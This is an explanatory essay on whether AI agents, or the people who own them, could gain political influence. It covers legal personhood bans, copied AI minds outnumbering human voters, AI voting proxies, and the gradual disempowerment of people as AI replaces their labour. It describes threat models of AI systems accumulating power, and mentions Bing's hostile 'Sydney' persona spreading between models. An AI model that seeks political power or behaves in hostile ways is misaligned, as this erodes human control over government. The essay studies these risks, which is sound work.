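# Whether AI agents could gain political influence, and how ownership and institutions decide it

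## What political power rests on, and what AI agents can do today

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software, accounts or other tools. Unlike a chatbot that answers one question, an agent told to sell a firm's surplus stock would find buyers, write to them, agree prices and book the lorries. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. As companies and public bodies hand more of their work to agents, economists, lawyers and AI researchers have begun to ask whether the agents, or the people who own them, could gain political influence, meaning the ability to change what a government decides, with or without a vote.

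### Where political influence comes from

Votes are the most visible source of influence, and in most elections each counts the same. Holding office gives more direct influence, since ministers, judges and tax inspectors make decisions themselves. Money pays for campaigns, lobbyists, lawyers and sometimes bribes, and a government that wants investment has reason to listen to those who can withhold it. People whose work a country needs can stop working, and a government that relies on income tax benefits from keeping them employed. Persuasion changes what voters and officials want. All of this is backed by force, which includes the willingness of soldiers and police to carry out orders.

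*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, so it treats knowledge and public storytelling separately where the list above has only persuasion. The choice of list matters less than the fact that each source of power can be used to gain others. For example, money can pay for persuasion that wins votes, and the people those votes put in office then hand out money.

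People can also lose influence without AI agents gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If a benefits office comes to rely on software that none of its staff can correct, claimants and officials both lose some control over who gets paid, but the software gains none because it has no goals. Evidence about whether people are losing influence therefore does not settle whether agents are gaining it, or vice versa.

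### How a group that loses legal power can win it back

Political scientists and economists call power that the law grants, such as a vote or an office, de jure power. De facto power comes from wealth, organisation, force or doing work that others need. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) gives the standard account of how the two interact, using a mathematical model to explain why major extensions of political rights have sometimes changed so little.

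In the model, a small elite of M members and a much larger group of L citizens contest power in each period. Each person decides how much to spend on their group's power, which could mean paying bribes, capturing a political party or hiring armed men. The elite's power is its total spending multiplied by φ, the amount of power gained per unit of money. The citizens' power is the sum of three parts: their spending, a random amount that reflects how well a large crowd happens to organise in that period, and a fixed bonus η, their de jure power, which they receive only in a democracy. The stronger side chooses the economic rules for the current period and the political regime for the next.

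Only the elite ends up spending on political power, because the gains are divided among few people. Under the rules it prefers, the elite can hold wages below the market level and keep the difference. Suppose a million citizens each produce 1 unit, and an elite of 1,000 imposes a wage system that leaves workers 60% of income and loses 10% of output because coerced labour is inefficient. (The figures are illustrative, but the formulas are Acemoglu and Robinson's.) Each citizen then earns 0.54 instead of 1, a loss of 0.46, while each member of the elite gains 360. A citizen who paid for resistance would bear the whole cost and get a tiny part of the benefit, so every citizen leaves it to others and none of them pays.

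When the country becomes a democracy, η, the democratic bonus, starts to count against the elite. Members of the elite still spend until one more unit of money brings one more unit of expected gain, and democracy has not changed the prize for winning. If φ, the power that each unit of money buys, is also unchanged, the elite fully offsets the reform by spending more until its chance of winning is back where it was. The extra spending is η/(φM) per member. With an elite of 1,000, a democratic bonus of 500 units of power and a φ of 1, each member spends an extra half unit for a possible gain of 360. If money buys less power in a democracy than it did before, the offset is only partial, and the elite wins less often but still sometimes wins.

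Acemoglu and Robinson then assume that abolishing democracy is harder than changing its economic rules. The result is what they call captured democracy, in which elections continue for long stretches while economic policy follows the elite's wishes. In this version of the model, the elite even gets its way on economic policy more often in a democracy than outside one, because it is also spending to gain a chance to end the democracy. This last result depends on the model's mathematical form, as they acknowledge, and deserves less weight than the rest.

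Their historical case is the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained freedom and the vote, but landowners kept the plantation economy and its cheap labour for generations. They did so by making it hard for workers to move or find another employer, taking away the vote, and using intimidation and lynching. The South stayed relatively poor until the middle of the twentieth century.

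In the model, a reform can break this pattern in three ways. It can make φ smaller, for instance by protecting voters from local violence or parties from capture. It can shrink the prize, as competitive markets and free movement of workers do. Or it can make the citizens' legal advantage, η, so large that fighting it is no longer worthwhile, in which case the elite may give up and democracy lasts. A moderate increase in η can backfire, however, because it makes democracy worse for the elite and, in the basic model, leads them to spend so much more that their chances improve.

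Law still matters, but knowing who may vote is not enough to tell who governs. Acemoglu and Robinson point to nineteenth-century Britain, where a wider franchise led to important changes in policy, though they describe the comparisons across countries as mixed.

Applying the lesson to AI takes some care, because the model contains no machines and its elite starts out rich. An AI agent that owns nothing has no resources of its own to spend in such a contest, though a person who owns ten thousand agents may have a great deal. An analysis of any agent's political influence should therefore start by establishing who owns it.

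### Three relations between an agent and an owner

Much of the debate runs together three arrangements that differ in exactly this respect.

In the simplest case, a person uses an agent as a tool. A campaign manager has it draft letters to undecided voters, or a landlord has it file objections to a planning rule. Chin and Chiodo distinguish the entity, which sets goals, from the system it deploys to reach them. In their terms, the landlord is the entity and the agent is part of the system, so if the objections succeed, the landlord gains influence and the agent does not.

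An agent can also manage a company that people own. It sets prices, hires contractors and answers suppliers, while the profit goes to shareholders, who can replace it. A bill from Argentina's government would give companies of this kind their own legal form. The owners face what Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, calls the agential-alignment problem, in which a firm must make sure that semi-autonomous agents, human or algorithmic, serve its objectives and not narrower interests. Shareholders have always faced this problem with human executives. If shareholders could no longer follow what the agent does, it would hold de facto power over the firm without having any legal rights in it.

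The third arrangement gives the agent legal rights of its own. It can own assets, sign contracts and keep the income in its own name, without needing a person to back it. This is the only arrangement in which an agent could lawfully build up its own wealth to spend on politics.

A forecast that AI will "control" half the economy can mean different things depending on who owns the assets, even though the machinery and the agents' skill could be identical in each case. If agents manage factories on behalf of pension funds, the pensioners are richer and may have a stronger political position than before. If the agents manage the same factories for six families, the families gain. If the agents own the factories, no human shareholder collects anything.

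### Ownership and legal personhood

Ownership here means the right to control an asset and to receive its income. The law often separates these rights. For example, a trustee decides how to invest a fund, and the beneficiary receives the proceeds. An AI agent that manages a company makes some decisions under authority delegated by the owners, but has no claim to the income.

To own anything, an agent would need legal personhood, which is the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. The law has long extended this status beyond human beings. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay on American bills about the status of AI, describes personhood as the capacity to bear rights and duties, and gives the corporation as its example. A corporation can own property, sign contracts and pay for the harm it does, but it generally cannot vote, although a few towns in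 Delaware let companies vote in local elections. Rights also vary among human beings. Children can inherit a house but not vote, and foreign residents can sign a lease but usually have no say in who governs the country.

Personhood is thus a bundle of rights, and a legislature or voters can grant some of them and withhold others. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) recounts that voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024, presumably without intending it to have every right a person has. So giving AI agents property rights would not also give them the vote. It is harder to say whether owning property would still bring them political influence, but Acemoglu and Robinson's model gives a reason to take that possibility seriously.

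### What agents can do, and what the law denies them

By late 2026, an agent with the right passwords can do much of what an office worker does at a screen. It can read and answer messages, search for information, write and run software, place orders and move money between accounts. According to Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors, AI systems already screen job applicants, decide loan applications, coordinate logistics and execute financial trades with little human involvement. The Regulatory Review also lists uses in health care and the military. Criminals use AI too. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with reported losses above $893 million, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*. That total covers people who used any kind of AI to cheat others, so it doesn't measure what agents do on their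 own.

*The Digital Gorilla* concludes from examples such as hiring and lending that certain advanced systems have become a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are describing the systems' function and do not attribute personhood to them. Their examples support the weaker claim that software now makes many decisions, but so far mostly with power delegated by firms, which the law still treats as the firms' own. An employer bought the screening software and can switch it off, and lending software decides on behalf of a bank.

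What agents may legally do is clearer than what they can do in practice. They cannot vote, because electoral law gives public votes to human beings and, in a few Delaware towns, to companies. They do not hold public office in their own right. Albania's prime minister named a chatbot a minister in 2025, but the formal decree made him responsible for it. Agents also cannot own property in their own name in the United States, where no state recognises an AI system as a person, so even if an agent holds the password to a bank account, the money belongs to somebody else.

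Several American states have gone further and written the exclusion into law. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee is probably the fourth. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reported that Tennessee's bill was awaiting the governor's signature in late April, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* lists it among the four that have passed, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June. Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but it seems to have gone no further. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a law on AI in schools as one of the state's only AI rules, and reports that Representative Maynard wants to bring back some of his AI proposals.

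The wording of these measures determines which of the three arrangements they affect. The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or those of a person other than an individual, so it rules out both human and company-style legal status for an AI system. Oklahoma's bill expressly left the legal standing of corporations unchanged, according to a summary by the legislative tracker BillTrack50, so a company that an agent runs from day to day would have remained a legal person. A stricter Missouri bill would bar AI from owning property or serving as a manager or director of a company, and would make the owner or user responsible for any harm, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). It had not become law when KBIA reported on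 it in March.

The sponsors of most of these bills cite religion, child safety and above all liability, rather than fear of AI in politics. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". What agents may own is still a political decision, open to the same pressures as any other. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, and a lawsuit against Utah's was pending in June 2026. The exclusion is therefore less final than Tony Rost suggests in his Regulatory Review article, which objects that the laws close the question permanently because none of them contains an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review.

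There are five competing views of where this leads. One is that AI agents could come to outnumber human voters. Another is that people could lose influence gradually, without any takeover. A third is that power could go to whoever owns the AI, and a fourth is that institutions and slow adoption could keep AI subordinate. The fifth, more a proposal than a forecast, is that agents should receive property rights and run companies. Supporters of these views disagree about whether property turns into political influence, whether a state that does not need its people's work still serves them, whether agents would act together and could sway voters, and whether spreading ownership would keep people in control.

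## The view that AI agents could outnumber human voters

The first view is that AI agents could outnumber human voters. A computer can copy a program exactly in moments, whereas a person takes about eighteen years to reach voting age. If a country gave one vote to each person and each AI agent, its elections would eventually depend on who had made the most copies.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) supposes that some digital minds, software systems that may have interests that count morally, will one day have as good a claim to equal treatment as people have. Firms will build more hardware as long as the minds running on it earn more than it costs. A handful of such minds could therefore grow into a huge population within part of a human lifetime, while humans would need centuries to do the same. Ordinary democratic principles would then give the digital majority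 control of the government, including welfare payments and property rules. If the state paid everyone an equal basic income, the payment would have to shrink as the digital population grew, until it could no longer keep a human alive, though it might still keep a digital mind running.

This scenario requires that agents have votes, that copying them is cheap and lawful, and that they mostly vote the same way. They need not be hostile, break the law or be cleverer than people. Whether they would vote alike is a separate question with its own evidence, but copies begin with the same values, and a person who wants votes can choose which mind to copy. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person,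 one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

Copying would also give an elite like the one in Acemoglu and Robinson's model a new way to turn money into votes, by paying for computing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines an AI that costs $10 a month to keep running. At that price, running three million extra voters for the month of an election would cost $30 million. Much of the power of those votes would belong to whoever paid for the hardware and chose what to run on it.

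### How soon agents could outnumber people

In an illustrative case, a country with 150 million human voters gives the vote to one million AI agents, and the number of agents doubles every year. There would be 32 million agents after five years and 128 million after seven, and they would equal the human voters after about 7.2 years. If the doubling continued until a child born on the day the agents got the vote could vote at 18, there would be 262 billion agents, or about 1,750 for every human voter.

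The time to parity is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(H/A), where H is the number of human voters and A is the starting number of agents. The growth rate affects this time much more than the starting number does. A thousand agents doubling every year would reach parity in about 17 years, while a million agents doubling once a decade would need 72 years.

Agents that voted together could decide a close election even if human voters outnumbered them. If 150 million people split 51 to 49, the winning side leads by 3 million votes, and a bloc of slightly more than 3 million agents could reverse the result.

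| Growth in the number of agents, from 1 million | Time until agents match a 3-million-vote margin | Time until agents match 150 million human voters |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every month | under 2 months | about 7 months |
| Doubles every year | 1.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Doubles every three years | 4.8 years | 21.7 years |
| Doubles every ten years | about 16 years | about 72 years |
| Doubles every year, with a cap at 10 million | 1.6 years | never |
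| Doubles every year, with a cap at 2 million | never | never |

A cap of 10 million would hold agents to about 6% of the electorate, which is still enough to decide a close election. Agents could also trade their support to a human party that promised to raise the cap, so the limit would need constitutional protection. Even then, it would restrict only the number of agents, not their opinions. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the owner of a computer can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition. A million voters could therefore change allegiance overnight while the total stayed the same.

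A waiting period would only delay the point at which AI voters outnumber human voters. If every new copy had to exist for 18 years before it could vote, the two groups would be equal in number after about 25 years.

Steady doubling is the most doubtful assumption, because each doubling takes as much new hardware and electricity as all the existing agents use. Shulman and Bostrom expect growth to continue only until it meets other constraints, such as a shortage of natural resources. But in the example, AI agents outnumber people after just over seven doublings, so those constraints would have to limit growth early to keep people in the majority.

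### Minds that run faster than people

Elections are also designed for voters who live at roughly the same pace. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world of "ems", computer emulations of scanned human brains. The cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so anyone who can pay for the hardware can speed one up, and Hanson takes a thousand times human speed as typical. An em at that speed lives through 18 years in less than a week, which makes a voting age of 18 almost meaningless. It lives through 4,000 years between elections held four years apart.

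Hanson estimates that the em economy would double every few weeks and that the whole era would last a year or two, while humans hardly changed. The institutions ems adopted, such as the random juries of voters and the sale of votes and citizenship that he lists, could therefore come and go within one four-year parliamentary term.

His timetable is rough because he gets the length of the era by extending a pattern from only three earlier ones (foraging, farming and industry). He also assumed that emulations would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability, and the agents companies sell today are not scanned brains. But the argument about speed doesn't depend on scanning. Shulman and Bostrom also expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware.

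Most of Hanson's ems are temporary. An em copies itself at the start of a working day, and the copies retire or end when the day is over. If every em had a vote, an election would count workers who had existed for only a few hours, which helps explain why Hanson thinks one em, one vote "works badly". He thinks shifting coalitions of clans, each made up of all the copies of one original person, might dominate politics. He does not expect ems to act as a single bloc.

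### What counts as one agent

These calculations assume that someone can count the agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets his AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends out a group of small, cheap agents to test the router. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because some part of this group connected it to a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist. Arbel and his co-authors ask how many AI actors there were. The assistant and its copies could count as one, since they began as identical, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

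An electoral register would need a rule for counting AI agents, and each way of counting gives a strange result. If the unit is the model, meaning the trained program that a company releases, one vote covers millions of agents working for different people. If the unit is the running copy, the total changes by the minute and anyone can raise it with a single command. Kimi K2.5, which Arbel and colleagues cite, can already direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task. If the unit is the conversation, a new voter appears whenever somebody opens a chat window. Counting by hardware doesn't work either, because a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world.

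Arbel and colleagues write about liability rather than elections, and they distinguish two ways of identifying AIs. Thin identification ties each action of an AI to a human principal, much as banks must know their customers. Thick identification divides AI systems into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals, and they consider it far harder than identifying people. Giving AI agents their own votes would require thick identification. To achieve it, they propose a kind of company that AIs manage and people own. The managers would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might waste the company's money, so each company should come to act as a single coherent actor.

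Agents with the same goals gain from pooling their property, but if every registered unit had a vote, they would gain from splitting into as many units as the registrar would accept.

Schwitzgebel's "fission-fusion monster" raises a problem that even a perfect register would not solve. The monster is one individual on Monday, splits into a thousand copies on Tuesday, and merges on Wednesday into one individual who remembers what all the copies did. On Thursday it divides again, and this time 200 of the copies go on to lead separate lives. If every copy has a vote, the monster can gain votes by dividing just before an election. If all the copies share one vote, each of the 200 has a thousandth of another citizen's vote and can regain a full vote only by merging back, which may resemble death for someone with a separate life.

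*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a reply to Bostrom and Shulman's list, makes the similar but broader complaint that the list is too anthropomorphic. It argues that the list tries to apply the spirit of human rights declarations to a world that will not fit their categories.

### Rules that could stop copies from deciding elections

Shulman and Bostrom test proposed rules for digital minds by asking whether people would accept the same rules for themselves. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, they would surely restrict how fast anyone could do it. The law might set quotas or require parents to post a bond large enough to support each child. Similar limits on copying digital minds would therefore not be mere prejudice.

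These limits on copying would still have drawbacks. A quota restricts a freedom that human parents keep, and a bond makes reproduction easier for the rich. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any computer that can run such minds, including private ones, so enforcement would reach into people's homes. Hanson agrees that strong limits on copying would require strong surveillance, and doubts that states could manage it. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that illegally mass-produced copies might have less political power than similar minds created lawfully. This would remove the reward for cheating, but it would penalise the copies for what their maker did.

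Alternatively, the law could require anyone who makes copies of themselves to share their vote with the copies. A lineage of a thousand would then have one vote in total, so copying would add no votes. But Schwitzgebel's 200 independent copies would each have only a small fraction of a vote. The rule also depends on telling a copy from a new mind, and a developer could train a thousand slightly different systems and claim a vote for each.

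Schwitzgebel considers giving agents a fraction of a vote. If the best estimate is that an AI system has a 15% chance of being a person in the full moral sense, perhaps it should have 15% of a vote. In the example above, it would then take a billion agents to match 150 million people, and with yearly doubling they would reach that number in ten years instead of 7.2. Cutting each agent's vote by 85% therefore delays the match by less than three years. Schwitzgebel also rejects the compromise as unfair, because it makes agents second-class citizens if they are persons and takes some influence from people for nothing if they are not.

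Hanson thinks that votes weighted by speed could work for ems (emulated human brains), though only with intrusive monitoring. If votes were proportional to speed, an em running at a thousand times human speed would have a thousand votes. It would gain no votes by splitting into a thousand human-speed copies, which need about the same hardware. But more spending on computers would then buy more votes, and a human would have one vote while a typical em had a thousand.

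A constitution could also give people and agents separate chambers and require both to approve each law. Agents could then not pass a law that the human chamber opposed, no matter how many copies existed. But the size of each group would no longer affect its power. A thousand agents could block a law that 150 million people wanted, and if a hundred billion agents had a real moral claim to equality, a tiny human minority would hold a permanent veto over them. Critics already make a milder version of this complaint about upper houses that ignore population, such as the United States Senate.

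Shulman and Bostrom are willing to defend some lasting privileges for humans as a practical compromise while the moral questions remain open. They compare this to how societies protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also warn that earlier generations used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other people. Designing new minds that want to uphold the arrangement could make it last, but this troubles them too, because the designers would be relying on consent they had created themselves.

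A country would need to adopt any such rule before giving agents the vote, because afterwards the agents would have a say in whether to keep it and a reason to oppose it.

### Agents that vote as people's proxies

AI agents could also come to cast most of a country's votes on people's behalf, even if the agents had no votes of their own. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes a personal AI that learns its owner's political views from past votes and conversations. At first it would only advise, but later it might vote by itself when the owner's position was clear and ask the owner when it was not. Because the proxy would do the reading, a ballot could contain hundreds of questions with more choices than yes and no. In the most ambitious version, millions of proxies would debate and vote on legislation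 in a single assembly.

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes much the same thing and calls it a "democratic swarm". Each citizen has one agent, decides how much freedom to give it, and can step in on any matter. She credits Gudiño with proposing an earlier version in 2018. According to Lavi, a later study by Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues represented each person by a short list of demographic facts and preferences between pairs of options, which is far less than a real delegate.

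AI proxies appeal to supporters of direct democracy because few people have time to study every bill, and those who take part now tend to be better off or more motivated than those who don't. Proxies would also avoid the problem of how to count agents, because the voters on the register would still be human. Thin identification is enough when each agent acts for one known voter, and a citizen who ran a thousand copies of a proxy would still have one vote.

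The danger is that the proxies would be so similar. Building a capable model is expensive, so millions of people might well rely on proxies that run on the same one. Suppose 150 million people vote in a referendum, 100 million of them through such proxies, and the model gets 2% of their votes wrong. If the mistakes fall about equally on both sides, they nearly cancel out. But if they all turn a yes into a no, 2 million votes change sides and the gap shifts by 4 million, more than the 3-million margin in a 51–49 result. Each owner would notice at most an occasional error.

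Schneier and Sanders worry that a proxy could lean towards the views of the company that built it, or that someone could hack it. They would have the proxy check its guesses with its owner, who can correct it. They also fear that people who stop arguing about politics may begin to accept the AI's account of what they think, which would weaken that safeguard. Lavi adds that the agents would get most of their information from digital media, so propaganda could reach them directly, quickly and on a large scale. She suggests that citizens might choose their agents' sources, though this would not help if the model the agents share was flawed.

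Lavi worries most about who would set the system up. Somebody with central power would have to build it and then step aside, which people who have worked to gain power rarely do. She calls her own proposal almost "paradoxical" for this reason, but defends it as a wager, since a model nobody develops will certainly never be used. Until the builders stepped aside, they would hold much of the influence the swarm is supposed to distribute. Although a proxy is legally its owner's tool, it may in practice also serve whoever trained it.

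### Whether an electorate would ever agree

Proxies might spread because they are convenient, but agents could get votes of their own only if human voters or their representatives granted them. There is little sign that they would. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), which Noble Predictive Insights conducted from 1 to 4 June, 77% of registered voters said that AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans. Only 11% thought that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% were unsure. Support was 11% among both Republicans and Democrats, but higher among respondents aged 18 to 29 (21%) and Black respondents (24%).

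The poll question was about rights in general, and many people who would let an agent own property would presumably still refuse it a vote. A single poll can't show what the same people would think after decades of living with more capable systems, and the figure for younger voters may reflect their age as much as their generation. The poll is still strong evidence about the near future, and it is consistent with the laws against AI personhood that several American states have passed. The main precedent for nonhuman voters is small, since only a few Delaware towns let companies vote.

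AI agents can enter a country even if they are denied the vote. At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AIs to immigrants who will arrive in their millions, at the speed of light and without visas, as The Christian Post reported. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he expected them to take jobs and change cultures, and warned that their loyalties might lie with foreign companies or governments. Human immigrants also work in a country and change it for years before they can vote, if they ever can, so the comparison supports the idea that agents can be present without being citizens. It is less useful on numbers, because agents, unlike immigrants, can be copied a thousand times before the next election. It can also mislead about loyalty, because immigrants have loyalties of their own, whereas an agent working for a foreign company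 is carrying out that company's instructions, so the country's dispute is with the company.

Schwitzgebel gives a reason to doubt that the public's refusal will last, or that it would always be right. He expects engineers to build systems of "debatable personhood", which could reasonably be considered either persons in the full moral sense or nothing of the kind. Theories of consciousness disagree too widely to settle the question, and he doesn't expect them to converge soon. He expects people to grow fond of machines that talk and plead like human beings. He thinks the first people to demand rights for these machines will be a small and mistaken minority, but that their movement could grow large enough to influence governments and may eventually have a reasonable case.

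Society then faces what he calls the full rights dilemma. If a system again has a 15% chance of being a person, deleting it to save $10 a month is morally like exposing a human being to a 15% risk of death for the same saving. Deleting millions of such systems could be among the worst wrongs any society has committed. A majority vote can make the deletion legal, but it isn't evidence about whether the system can suffer.

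Yet granting full rights requires sacrifices. In a fire, rescuers would have to save six robots that might be persons rather than five humans who certainly are. Equal rights would presumably include the vote, and Schwitzgebel calls this step "a head-first leap into risk" if the systems are numerous. He argues that either choice could end in catastrophe, and he does not say that society should refuse to take the step. His argument is strongest when applied to protection from harm. A legislature could avoid the copying problem by forbidding the mistreatment of AI systems while withholding the vote, as it does with animals. In Schwitzgebel's terms, though, this would deny equality to any system that really was a person.

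Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Mara Garza would prefer that nobody create systems whose personhood is in doubt. Under their "Design Policy of the Excluded Middle", developers would either stop well short of anything that might be a person or build only systems that clearly are persons, and treat them as persons. Schwitzgebel admits that the policy could block valuable technology and would need an unlikely degree of coordination among companies and governments. It would also settle the voting question only for developers who stopped short, because a system that was clearly a person would have an undisputed claim to an equal vote, and so would every copy of it.

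## The view that people could lose influence gradually, without a takeover

People could keep every vote they have now and still lose most of their influence, if elections came to decide less and less. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen step by step, through ordinary decisions to let AI do people's work. No AI system would have to seek power or disobey anyone. A company might automate its sales office to save money, or a ministry its letters to save time, and each decision would look sensible to whoever made it.

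### Why institutions serve people, and why that could change

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and governments give people at least some of what they want. People deliberately exert some control over these systems, as when citizens vote, customers choose between shops or workers go on strike. The systems also depend on people. A factory needs workers, an army needs soldiers willing to fight, and a state that taxes wages needs people to earn them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may matter more than control, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

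AI that did the work more cheaply would end this dependence. Deliberate control would also weaken, because much of it works by withholding something others need. A strike would cost an employer nothing if software could do the strikers' jobs, and a boycott by people with little money would cost a shop little. Votes would still count in law, but a government that ignored voters would risk less if it needed neither their taxes nor their labour. AI could also make existing faults worse, for example by giving a company that already profits from keeping people gambling better tools for doing it.

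Competition makes it hard for anyone to opt out of handing decisions to AI. Suppose two freight companies each spend £95 on a delivery and charge £100. One lets agents choose routes and set prices, which cuts its cost per delivery to £80, and it lowers its price to £90. The other keeps people in charge and loses £5 on every delivery if it matches that price. Its owners may prefer human control, but they cannot cover that loss indefinitely. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on armies and governments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls this the default outcome. He expects those who cede more control to AI to win at every level, until people have lost control of events and of most resources.

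Neither text measures how strong this pressure is, though its strength matters a great deal. In the freight example, the pressure disappears if the law requires both companies to keep a human dispatcher and inspectors enforce the rule. But a foreign competitor may be free to ignore the rule, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more money such a rule costs, the more reason companies have to evade it.

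### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share as remarkably stable for over a century. Firms make what people want largely because people earn money by working and then spend it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to decide what to calculate, whereas AI might do both. Firms and students may also stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to acquire it, which makes people easier to replace.

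Workers may get no warning from their wages, which could be higher than ever a few years before their work loses its value. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people direct a shrinking part of the economy, though they may be richer than before through shares or state payments. In the absolute kind, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities even though total output is growing. Absolute disempowerment would reach everyone only if much of the spending in the economy no longer served any person's wishes, because human owners who still received the profits of AI-run businesses could keep buying food.

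Culture, including beliefs, habits, art and news, has so far needed people to spread it. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful beliefs can become. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most stories and arguments, a belief could spread without benefiting the people who held it. It could also spread faster than people learned to resist it.

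Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. Evidently, a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through public writing. The example is much weaker evidence about people losing influence, because Sydney did little harm and AI companies now usually modify their models to suppress such behaviour.

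The argument about the state draws on the history of oil states. It starts from the idea that a state needs taxpayers, as well as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or use their own judgement. AI could take over both the work that pays for the state and the work of running it, even while elections continue. Governments would have reasons to let this happen, since AI could cut costs, help them keep up with rival states, and replace officials who take bribes or refuse orders on principle. Better surveillance could also let a government stop protests before they start.

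### Whether the losses would reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links through which one institution can correct another can also spread harm between them. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but companies can use their money to influence both policy and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. An AI company could likewise use its profits to lobby for weaker rules and promote wider use of AI, and so earn more profits.

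Protecting people's influence in one area can also weaken it in another. If AI took most jobs, the state could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could again buy what they need, but they would depend on a state that no longer relied on taxing their wages. Similarly, a state that polices AI propaganda to protect voters gains power over what they hear.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper, Tom Davidson asks why three systems that now serve people would not help keep one another serving people. The paper's best answer is that the same incentive acts on all three at once. Companies, ministries and individuals each gain something by using more AI, so an institution expected to correct the others is probably changing too.

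Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, it describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often organised against new technologies and changed how they were used. He cites the historian Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. Jedlička still does not expect a calm outcome, because people who expect AI to replace them might cause upheaval before it does, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

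His objection is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show who would win the conflict. The paper's reasoning implies that opposition would work best early, while employers still needed workers and governments still needed human police.

### A tax office that automates in stages

The example of a single tax office can show where a vote stops making a difference. Suppose the office fines small businesses that file late. One party promises to be strict, and the other promises to forgive first mistakes. The election's influence on fines is the difference between how many the office would issue under one party and how many under the other. The figures below are illustrative.

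| What the office has automated | Fines a year if the strict party wins | Fines a year if the lenient party wins | Difference the election makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Drafting of letters and guidance | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Advice, which ministers can test | 95,000 | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| Advice, which ministers always accept | 75,000 | 75,000 | 0 |
| Decisions, under rules ministers can change and check | 100,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
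| Decisions, under rules nobody can change or check | 75,000 | 75,000 | 0 |

AI drafting changes little as long as officials read the drafts. They need to read closely, because far fewer businesses would be forgiven if a draft defined a "first mistake" as the first in a company's entire history rather than the first in three years.

At the next stage, the software forecasts that leniency would cost £400 million and offers the minister three options. The minister needs independent economists to challenge the forecast and ask for a fourth option, and otherwise has to choose from the list. If every minister accepts the top recommendation, the election no longer affects the fines, even though an elected person signs every order.

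Automating the decisions themselves can increase a voter's influence. Human officials who dislike leniency can delay it or apply it grudgingly, but software that follows the minister's rule will forgive every business that qualifies. This works only if the minister can rewrite the rule and somebody can check the results. If the office decides two million cases a year and a careful review takes 15 minutes, it would need about 310 full-time officials to review them all. An office that had cut its reviewers to 30 could check about one case in ten.

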